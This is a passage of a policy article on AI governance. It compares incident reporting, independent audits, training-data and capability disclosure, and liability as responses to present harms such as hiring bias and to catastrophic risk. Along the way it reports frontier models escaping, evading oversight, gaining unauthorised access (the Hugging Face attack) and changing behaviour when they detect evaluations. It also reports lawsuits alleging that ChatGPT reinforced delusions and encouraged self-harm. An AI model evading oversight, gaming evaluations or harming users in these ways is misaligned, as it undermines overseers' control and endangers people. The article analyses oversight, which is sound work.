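| SB 53: access to weights, with death or injury | No | No |
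| SB 53: harm from a catastrophic risk | No, the damage was far too small | No, discrimination is not on the list |
| SB 53: loss of control, with death or injury | No, there was no injury | No |
| SB 53: deception of the developer | Doubtful; California said the attack fell below the threshold | No |
| EU Article 73 | Probably not, since the models were not a high-risk system in use | Yes under the draft guidance, once the rules apply |
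| EU Article 55 | Disputed | Possibly, if the tool runs on a covered model that contributed to the harm |

No definition clearly covers both events. The American laws do not cover present harms, a limitation that critics raised in CalMatters (2025) before SB 53 took effect. But the Hugging Face attack shows that such laws can also miss the kind of warning that people worried about catastrophe most want. The break-in harmed Hugging Face, but as evidence about loss of control it was closer to a near miss, and SB 53 requires near misses to be reported in only one narrow case.

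### Would a lower threshold serve both agendas?

Arnold and Llerena want developers to report unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures, even when nobody has been harmed. A growing number of proposals take this approach. A June draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers models that try to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, and credible attempts to steal weights. Three of the four triggers in another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, require no harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an article on LessWrong. In November a state report recommended that California expand its incident reporting, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That announcement followed what it called dozens of recent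 escapes.

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has also asked California to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face attack but would not help the rejected applicant.

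Legislators can lower a reporting threshold by requiring less harm before a company must report or by including more types of harm. People who claim that low thresholds help everyone tend to conflate the two. Most current American proposals concentrate on requiring less harm. A law that required reports of every suspicious act by a frontier model could still fail to cover a tool that had turned away thousands of women. To address both present harms and catastrophic risk, legislators would have to add rights violations to the list of reportable harms, as the EU has done.

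Either change produces more reports, and someone has to read them. Suppose a state office receives ten reports of serious harm a year, and developers begin to report 300 near misses for each one, the highest of the medical estimates. At two hours each, the 3,000 additional reports would take 6,000 hours to read, or a full year's work for three or four people. The ten reports a year and the two-hour reading time are invented, but a state could afford a staff of about this size.

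Everyday harm could produce more incident reports than the office can handle. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 2% of 500,000 applicants a year, separate reports would mean 10,000 filings. A single report on the flaw that caused the rejections, with an estimate of how many people it affected, would be more useful. But the vendor can write that report only if it compares rejection rates between groups, and a reporting duty alone gives it a reason not to. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that frontier developers may test less if only their own risk assessments trigger a duty to report, and they recommend minimum requirements for those assessments.

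Several other design choices would make reports easier to sort. Developers could send a brief notice at once and the details later, and could group less urgent events into periodic reports. A single intake point could pass each report to specialists in that kind of harm, so that someone who has lost a job offer would not need to know which office regulates the software. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already does this with reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, passing each to the agency responsible.

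Few victims would report to a government agency on their own, though. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, and only 10% told a government agency. A job applicant would likewise complain to the employer, if she suspected the software at all. The EU AI Act partly deals with this by requiring deployers who identify a serious incident to inform the provider and the authorities.

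California has not decided how it will sort incident reports. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. The statute already requires the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' reports, but the office only "may" review reports from the public. If legislators widened the law to cover discrimination without funding more staff, the office would have to read developers' reports of near misses first, and complaints from rejected applicants could go unread.

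## Independent audits

Under a reporting law, a company usually judges its own system first. In an independent audit, an outsider judges it, ideally before anyone gets hurt. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that outside assessors could have fewer conflicts of interest than a company's own staff and bring a wider range of expertise. Arnold and Toner expected both camps to support audits, but auditing hiring tools is very different work from testing frontier models.

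### What every audit needs

Any audit of AI depends on the same six arrangements. The auditor must be independent, which means at least that it did not build the system and does not profit from its sales. It needs access to the system or to records of what the system did. It also needs a standard, because nobody can judge from a measurement alone whether a product is acceptable. Somebody has to accredit auditors, or a company can hire the least thorough one. People outside the company have to see the results. Finally, a bad result must have a consequence, such as a fine or a compulsory repair.

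If one of these is missing, the others may be worth little. For example, an auditor with complete access to a model achieves little if the company can ignore the report.

### Impact ratios and capability tests

What the auditor measures depends on the harm. New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each group of applicants. A group's selection rate is the share of its members whom the tool advances, and the ratio compares this with the rate for the most successful group:

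impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold in the federal 80% rule. Of every 1,000 women who apply, 300 advance, whereas 500 would advance at the men's rate.

An audit's result depends heavily on which data it uses. Under certain conditions, the city lets employers that use the same tool rely on one audit that pools their records. Suppose a second employer's version of the tool advances 60% of women and 50% of men, and each employer has 100 applicants of each sex. Pooled, the tool advances 90 of 200 women and 100 of 200 men, for a ratio of 0.9, which looks fine even though the first employer's ratio is still 0.6. Auditors may also leave out particular time periods if they disclose the choice, according to *From Transparency to Accountability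 and Back* (2024).

A dangerous-capability test assesses what a model could do if someone misused it, or if it acted on its own. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists what outside testers examined in GPT-5: working alone for long periods, scheming against oversight, planning laboratory work and hacking. To test hacking, testers might build a copy of a company's network, hide a protected file in it, and tell the model to fetch the file.

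A bias auditor wants to know how a tool treats applicants as a group, while a capability tester wants to know the worst that a model can do. Even a low success rate matters to the tester, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

This makes a clean result harder to trust. The testers may have used poor tools or given up too early, and a more patient criminal might do better. The model may also have detected the test and changed its behaviour. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI on how models' awareness of evaluation affects their behaviour. A bias auditor who works from past hiring records avoids this problem, because the tool made those decisions before the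 audit began.

Capability testers also have no equivalent of the 80% rule. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors intend, and that people disagree about which risks matter most and how they might arise.

### What happened in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, although federal discrimination law still applies.

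The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool counts if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human's conclusion. An employer whose recruiters look at the score alongside other things can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and doesn't have to tell anyone.

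For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (fewer than 5% of employers) and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting an audit. Some may not have used the kind of tool the law covers, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The paper uses "null compliance" to mean that an outsider can't tell these cases from a violation.

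Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but the published audits may also overrepresent good results, because an employer with a bad result has an obvious reason to reconsider whether the law covers it.

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city department that enforces Local Law 144. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that his staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the department had found one. Nobody had proved these violations, but the gap is too wide to be explained by a few borderline cases. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) quotes the Comptroller as calling enforcement "ineffective".

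In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt list inconsistent handling of complaints and few proactive checks among the failings. The department had particular trouble spotting violations by employers that disclosed nothing, which are the ones an inspector most needs to find. The city has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

New York's record provides little evidence about whether bias audits work when companies carry them out, but it does show that an audit requirement is weak if companies decide privately whether it applies to them. The city could require every large employer to file a declaration, including those that claim to use no covered tool. A false declaration would then be a violation in itself, and an employer that filed nothing would clearly be breaking the rule. Frontier laws have less of this problem, because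 companies have less room to reinterpret their training compute or revenue.

### Auditors at the frontier companies

Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo audits from January 2028. Until then, outside audits of American frontier models are mostly voluntary. The broadest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed in September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

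The Accord originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review compliance by then. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

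The deadlines are in an odd order, since a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor would presumably check. Companies also set these standards themselves, so a company with lax standards could pass its audit.

According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls are meant to stop models from accessing digital or technical systems in unexpected ways. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description well. None of the deadlines concerns discrimination, so the Accord does not help the rejected job applicant.

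On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside groups would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether training rewards a model for subverting its developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect it from the model's reasoning.

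In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The pilot offers "scoped" access, which NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described as much more restrictive than that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of groups and was glad that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded that the company had not kept Altman's promise.

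Developers and assessors may also disagree over who controls publication. OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). That is sensible for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but a company could also use the delay to soften bad news. In an earlier assessment of several developers, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participants gave METR their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, but they also approved which non-public information METR could disclose. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will at least be able to learn what Apollo's evaluators could not check.

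### The FRONTIER Act

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would make some of this law. Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced it, and OpenAI endorsed mandatory outside reviews in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two kinds of outside check in the July version.

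The simpler audit is a yearly compliance audit, in which an independent auditor checks whether the company has done what the law and its own published safety plan require. It applies to developers that have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They must publish a redacted version of the report.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also retain a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO continuously assesses whether the company's precautions are good enough, and it can see unredacted records at any time. If it decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can restrict the model. Developers that break these rules face fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

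Under the IVO's unusual standard, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator may be able to estimate how often a model tries to escape, but deciding how many medical discoveries would justify that risk is a political question. Two competent IVOs could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the precautions are adequate.

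Fathom, which supports the bill, likes that IVOs would compete to improve their methods and could lose their licences for poor work. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, objects that the bill lacks truly independent verification and does not require companies to record events as they happen. Without such records, an auditor who arrives later can examine only what the company chose to keep.

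Trahan released a summary of an updated version of the bill on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The July version would also stop states from imposing new audit duties for catastrophic risk.

The table sets the July bill beside New York City's law and OpenAI's pilot.

| | Local Law 144 | OpenAI's pilot | FRONTIER Act (IVOs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | OpenAI | The developer, from licensed organisations |
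| Access | The law leaves it to the parties | On site, within an agreed scope | Unredacted, at any time |
| Standard | Impact ratio, with no pass mark | Research questions about alignment and safeguards | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk |
| Accreditation | None | None | Federal licence |
| After a bad result | No duty to change the tool | No legal penalty | Referral to the government if the danger is imminent |

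### Could one profession serve both agendas?

As currently designed, these audits are mostly independent in the sense used earlier. Local Law 144 deals only with bias, while the Accord and the FRONTIER Act concentrate on catastrophic risk. A single profession could still cover both, much as accountants who audit banks and those who audit mines follow common rules on evidence and conflicts of interest. It would need separate specialists, because someone who can calculate impact ratios cannot necessarily judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract specialised work while remaining responsible for it, and an audit firm could cover both fields in the same way.

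The obvious constraint is that few people have the necessary skills. If the other three groups at OpenAI sent teams as large as Apollo Research's, the company would have 24 outside evaluators. Doing the same at all six Accord companies would take 144. Routine bias audits are easier to scale. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing firm built to automate much of the work under Local Law 144. They also warn about unreliable data and about groups that the required tests overlook, so a good bias audit still needs people. The two agendas would compete for staff mainly for jobs that require knowledge of both statistics and large models, and the frontier companies can pay people with that knowledge far more than a city agency can.

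Both kinds of audit may be unreliable if the audited company pays for them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

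AI regulators could copy this by charging companies a fee and assigning the auditors themselves. The July version of the FRONTIER Act instead lets developers choose their auditors and has the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, report each year on whether IVOs are independent of the industry. A developer could still pick the most lenient licensed IVO. Assigning auditors would probably help, but it is uncertain how much. A second team of evaluators might fail to reproduce a model's behaviour even if the first team was honest, whereas anyone with the right equipment can remeasure a chimney's emissions.

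The two kinds of auditor also need access to different things. Frontier evaluators need internal models and records of the models' reasoning, which developers guard closely. Bias auditors need hiring results and applicants' demographic data, which the employer usually holds. Sometimes they also need to talk to applicants. If a blind woman can't complete a video interview and gives up, access to the model won't reveal her problem, and she may never appear in the data the auditor uses to calculate the ratio.

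Frontier audits could still help with some present harms. An evaluator who already has access to a frontier model could ask it to rank thousands of pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This would take little work compared with a four-month investigation of scheming, and a bias in the model could affect every hiring tool that runs on it. The test could not replace an audit of each tool, since a vendor's instructions and data can remove a bias or add one. But legislators who want frontier audits to cover present harms could start by requiring the CV test.

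Some people on the ethics side have the deeper objection that technical audits crowd out questions of justice. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, makes this point by describing how to improve the fairness, transparency and accountability of a system that turns elderly people into food. Similarly, a hiring tool that scores applicants' facial expressions might have an impact ratio of 1.0 even though no employer should use it. A legislature that has passed an audit law may feel that it has dealt with the matter, and the vendor can advertise the audit result.

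The danger is real, but it is a stronger argument against treating an audit as permission than against auditing. The EU AI Act bans social scoring and separately sets requirements for hiring tools, so legislators can ban some uses of AI while regulating others. People who want to ban a product also need evidence about it. A published ratio of 0.6 would give a rejected applicant evidence to show a court or a legislator, but in New York she would usually have found no audit.

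## Disclosure of training data and of dangerous capabilities

Transparency laws make a company describe its own AI system, usually on its website, whereas audits rely on outsiders to examine it. Disclosure is cheaper for governments, which don't have to find auditors. The people who call for transparency don't all want the same information. Artists, privacy campaigners and researchers who study bias want to know what data went into a model, while people who worry about catastrophes want to know what dangerous things the model can do and how its developer guards against them.

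### Training data

California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) to post a "high-level summary" of their training data since 1 January 2026. The summary must cover twelve topics, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* They include:

- the sources or owners of the datasets;
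- the kinds of data and roughly how much there is;
- whether the data includes copyrighted, licensed or personal material;
- when the developer collected it;
- whether the developer cleaned it, and why.

The law applies to systems released to the public in California since 2022, whether free or paid. It sets no minimum size, so it covers far more developers than SB 53. It contains no penalties of its own, so the state would probably have to enforce it through California's unfair competition law.

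Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025) says the law's stated aim is to help consumers compare AI systems. How much consumers learn depends on what "high-level" means, and the law doesn't define it. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup warns that some developers may think a bare list of sources is enough. If a data broker supplied everything, such a list might name only the broker.

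The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that the first summaries from OpenAI and Anthropic listed broad categories, such as publicly available information and data from partners, but named no specific datasets. Goodwin expects other developers to do the same. An illustrator who suspects that a company trained on her drawings may find a source and a date to investigate in its summary, but the law doesn't entitle her to a searchable list of works.

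A stricter bill, AB 412, would require Californian developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that this information often does not exist. A company that has scraped much of the web may indeed have no record of who owns each page.

Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, using a template from the EU's AI Office. Under the July 2025 template, developers list the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily, which for most companies means the top 10% of domains by volume of content. A newspaper could check whether its website is on the list, but it would not learn which articles the developer used.

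### Dangerous capabilities

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a risk plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company draws on national and international standards and how it defines and assesses its risk thresholds, according to the statutory text on Counsel Stack. Latham & Watkins notes that it must also cover the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its models.

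The developer must also publish a report with each new frontier model. According to Latham & Watkins, the report covers the model's capabilities and intended uses, the results of risk assessments, any outside evaluations, and the precautions the developer has taken. The developer may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety.

California's legislators expected safety to require more than publication. They wrote in the bill's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that it would also depend on developers taking care in proportion to the foreseeable risks.

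### What the public learns from one release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table shows what the laws require a company to publish for such a release and who might use the information.

| Document | What it makes public | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 summary | Sources and kinds of data, rough amounts, dates, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material | Artists looking for evidence; customers comparing models |
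| EU training-data summary | Large public datasets and the most heavily scraped websites | Publishers checking for their own sites; privacy regulators |
| SB 53 framework | How the company sets risk thresholds, protects weights and manages internal use | Watchdogs; legislators; other developers |
| SB 53 release report | Capabilities, intended uses, results of risk assessments, outside evaluations and precautions | Safety researchers; businesses that may build on the model |

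None of these documents would help the rejected job applicant much. A CV-ranking tool sold to employers may not count as generative AI offered to the public, so its vendor may not have to publish anything under AB 2013. Even if she found out that the tool ran on GPT-6 Astra, reading that OpenAI used public internet data would not show her whether the model favours men. Testing the model on matched CVs would be much more informative. Training-data summaries are therefore more useful for copyright and privacy than for bias.

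Training data disclosures can also help with catastrophic risk. A developer may remove papers on dangerous viruses from its data to make the model less useful to someone planning an attack, and AB 2013 requires developers to disclose whether and why they cleaned their data. Training data also affects how reliable a capability test is. If the data included the test questions, a high score may only show that the model remembers the answers.

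### The Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI published its SB 53 framework, the Frontier Governance Framework, in May 2026. The company said it would assess each new model in four categories: hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category and take precautions appropriate to that tier.

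In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and then GPT-6 Astra, without publishing a tier in any category for any of them.

OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. Under that policy, it rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the highest level. The company said the newer framework explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

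This answer is reasonable for hacking, since readers could at least see a rating, but poor for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. OpenAI might have assigned the missing tiers privately, but release reports under SB 53 are supposed to include risk assessment results.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that companies choose their own rules under SB 53 and then have to follow them. A company that gets into trouble over a specific promise therefore has a reason to make a vaguer one next time. Still, the Midas Project was able to make its complaint without inside information, by comparing OpenAI's published promises with its published release documents. A transparency law makes this kind of check possible.

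### What companies disclose

The best measurements of company transparency were made just before the two Californian laws took effect. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, giving one point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its capabilities and risks, and 36 concern its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information.

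| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

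Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They disclosed more about capabilities and risks, but often left out the methods outsiders would need to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Companies' responses to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also indicate which demands they resist. Independent experts wrote this voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and the Commission published it in July 2025. It has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and demonstrate compliance another way.

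The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It lists xAI separately, as a signatory of only the safety chapter. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

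xAI said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the Code would badly damage innovation. It called the copyright provisions overbroad, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*. So at least one company found commitments on catastrophic risk easier to accept than commitments on copyright.

That is only one company, though, and signing the Code is an imperfect test of willingness to publish. The Code's transparency chapter centres on a documentation form. The public summary of training data is a separate duty, which also binds companies that refuse to sign. xAI's score of 14 also suggests that it disclosed little about anything. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies, but mostly because they disclosed more about subjects such as usage policies.

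### Different reasons for secrecy

The companies at the extremes of the index, IBM and xAI, don't seem to have traded disclosure about data for disclosure about dangers. Such a trade-off would be expected if companies had a fixed willingness to disclose. IBM missed only five points, so it must have earned at least 29 of the 34 points for resources and at least 25 of the 30 for the model. xAI can have earned at most 14 in either group. The companies differ in many other ways, and IBM may have less to lose by disclosing because it is not a leader in developing the most capable models.

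The reasons for withholding the information also differ. Companies treat their choice of data as a trade secret. In its lawsuit against AB 2013, xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Disclosure can also invite copyright claims, which can be expensive. Anthropic settled one case for $1.5 billion.

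Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a judge doubted at a hearing that Meta had used only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period. A company facing such questions in court has little reason to publish a fuller list voluntarily.

The usual objection to publishing dangerous capabilities is that the information could be misused. Confidential filings to officials, like those SB 53 requires on developers' internal use of their models, partly address this objection. But a confidential filing doesn't help an artist, who needs to know for herself whether a model was trained on her work. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. That trend could give the safety community much of what it wants but leave artists with very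 little.

Legislators don't seem to have treated the two demands as rivals either. Newsom signed the data law, AB 2013, on 28 September 2024 and vetoed the safety bill, SB 1047, the next day. He doesn't seem to have meant the first as a substitute for the second, since his stated objection was to SB 1047's scope and he signed SB 53 a year later. The two demands are mostly independent, because they concern different information and face different objections.

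### xAI's lawsuit

The main exception is in the courts, where a ruling against training-data disclosure could weaken the safety laws too. xAI, now SpaceXAI, sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025. It argued that AB 2013 was too vague, took its trade secrets without compensation, and violated the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak.

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". The company appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, which heard arguments on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by 28 November,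 and the law remains in force.

Much depends on which of three tests the court applies. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain them:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws survive.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
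- Under Zauderer review, named after a Supreme Court case, the state may require companies to publish uncontroversial facts if the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive.

xAI wants strict scrutiny and California wants the most lenient test. Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny, and he cautioned that xAI might still win as the case develops.

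Sokhansanj and Arnold argue that states can compel companies to disclose facts more easily than judgements. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risks their products posed to children, partly because it required businesses to give opinions about harmful content. An assessment of catastrophic risk is also partly an opinion, while a list of data sources is factual, so SB 53 could be harder to defend than AB 2013, even though SB 53 lets companies set their own thresholds.

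A broad free-speech ruling for xAI against California's AB 2013 could also threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. A ruling based only on trade secrets or vagueness would probably harm those laws less. Almost 30 organisations and scholars, including AI policy, privacy and child-safety groups, have backed a joint brief defending AB 2013. Two of the law's defenders told Transformer they expected California to win but feared the consequences if it lost.

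Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly drafted law can set a precedent that makes better laws harder to defend. People who care mainly about catastrophic risk therefore have a reason to want the next training-data bill to be drafted carefully. By the same reasoning, a safety law would be easier to defend if it required developers to publish which tests they ran and how the model scored, rather than their opinion of how dangerous the model is.

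## Liability for routine injuries and for catastrophes

A developer can publish everything these laws require and still owe nothing to the people its model injures. Whether they can sue and win compensation depends on liability law, most of which is much older than AI. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to be careful. Liability could serve both agendas because it could apply to any harm, from one user's breakdown to an engineered pandemic, but a catastrophe could cost far more than a company owns and can pay.

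### Four legal routes

The most common claim is negligence. The injured person must show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. American courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent. A $1 million monitoring system that removes a 1% chance of $500 million in damage prevents $5 million in expected harm, so a company that went without it was probably careless.

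Carelessness is hard to prove when nobody fully understands how a model works. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that the claimant has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and under current American law, not building the model doesn't count as one.

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. Weil's essay *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of keeping a pet tiger and blasting with dynamite. People who do either must pay for the injuries they cause even if they took reasonable precautions, because the law treats these activities as abnormally dangerous. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development the same way.

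Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, such as an unreasonably dangerous design or inadequate warnings. Companies can dispute whether a chatbot is a product, since it produces words and the law generally treats books as ideas rather than products. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas in its output. The parties settled before trial.

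Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road or a river. Governments usually bring these claims, and they can ask a court to make the defendant stop and pay for the clean-up. In 2019, three companies settled such a claim by agreeing to pay $305 million to deal with old lead paint in Californian homes. Other courts have been wary of extending the doctrine this far. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson.

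The rejected job applicant would probably get little from any of these claims and would rely on discrimination law instead. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge ruled in 2024 that applicants could pursue discrimination claims against a company that supplies screening software to employers.

### The chatbot suits

Most of the injury claims against OpenAI concern people whose mental health collapsed while they were using ChatGPT. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued in August 2025. Others sued in November, including the family of Zane Shamblin, aged 23. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Shamblin's family in their complaint blame his illness and suicide on ChatGPT after its upgrade to GPT-4o.

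In February 2026, San Francisco judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve of these cases for joint handling and paused them until a trial judge could take over, as MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reported. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI's responsibility was still unresolved on 1 December, when KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the newer case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon.

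Some of the people suing never used the product. One woman says ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions and wrote false clinical-style reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026)). Suzanne Adams's son killed her and then himself. Her estate's lawsuit is among the coordinated cases, and OpenAI failed to stop a second suit over the same deaths, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

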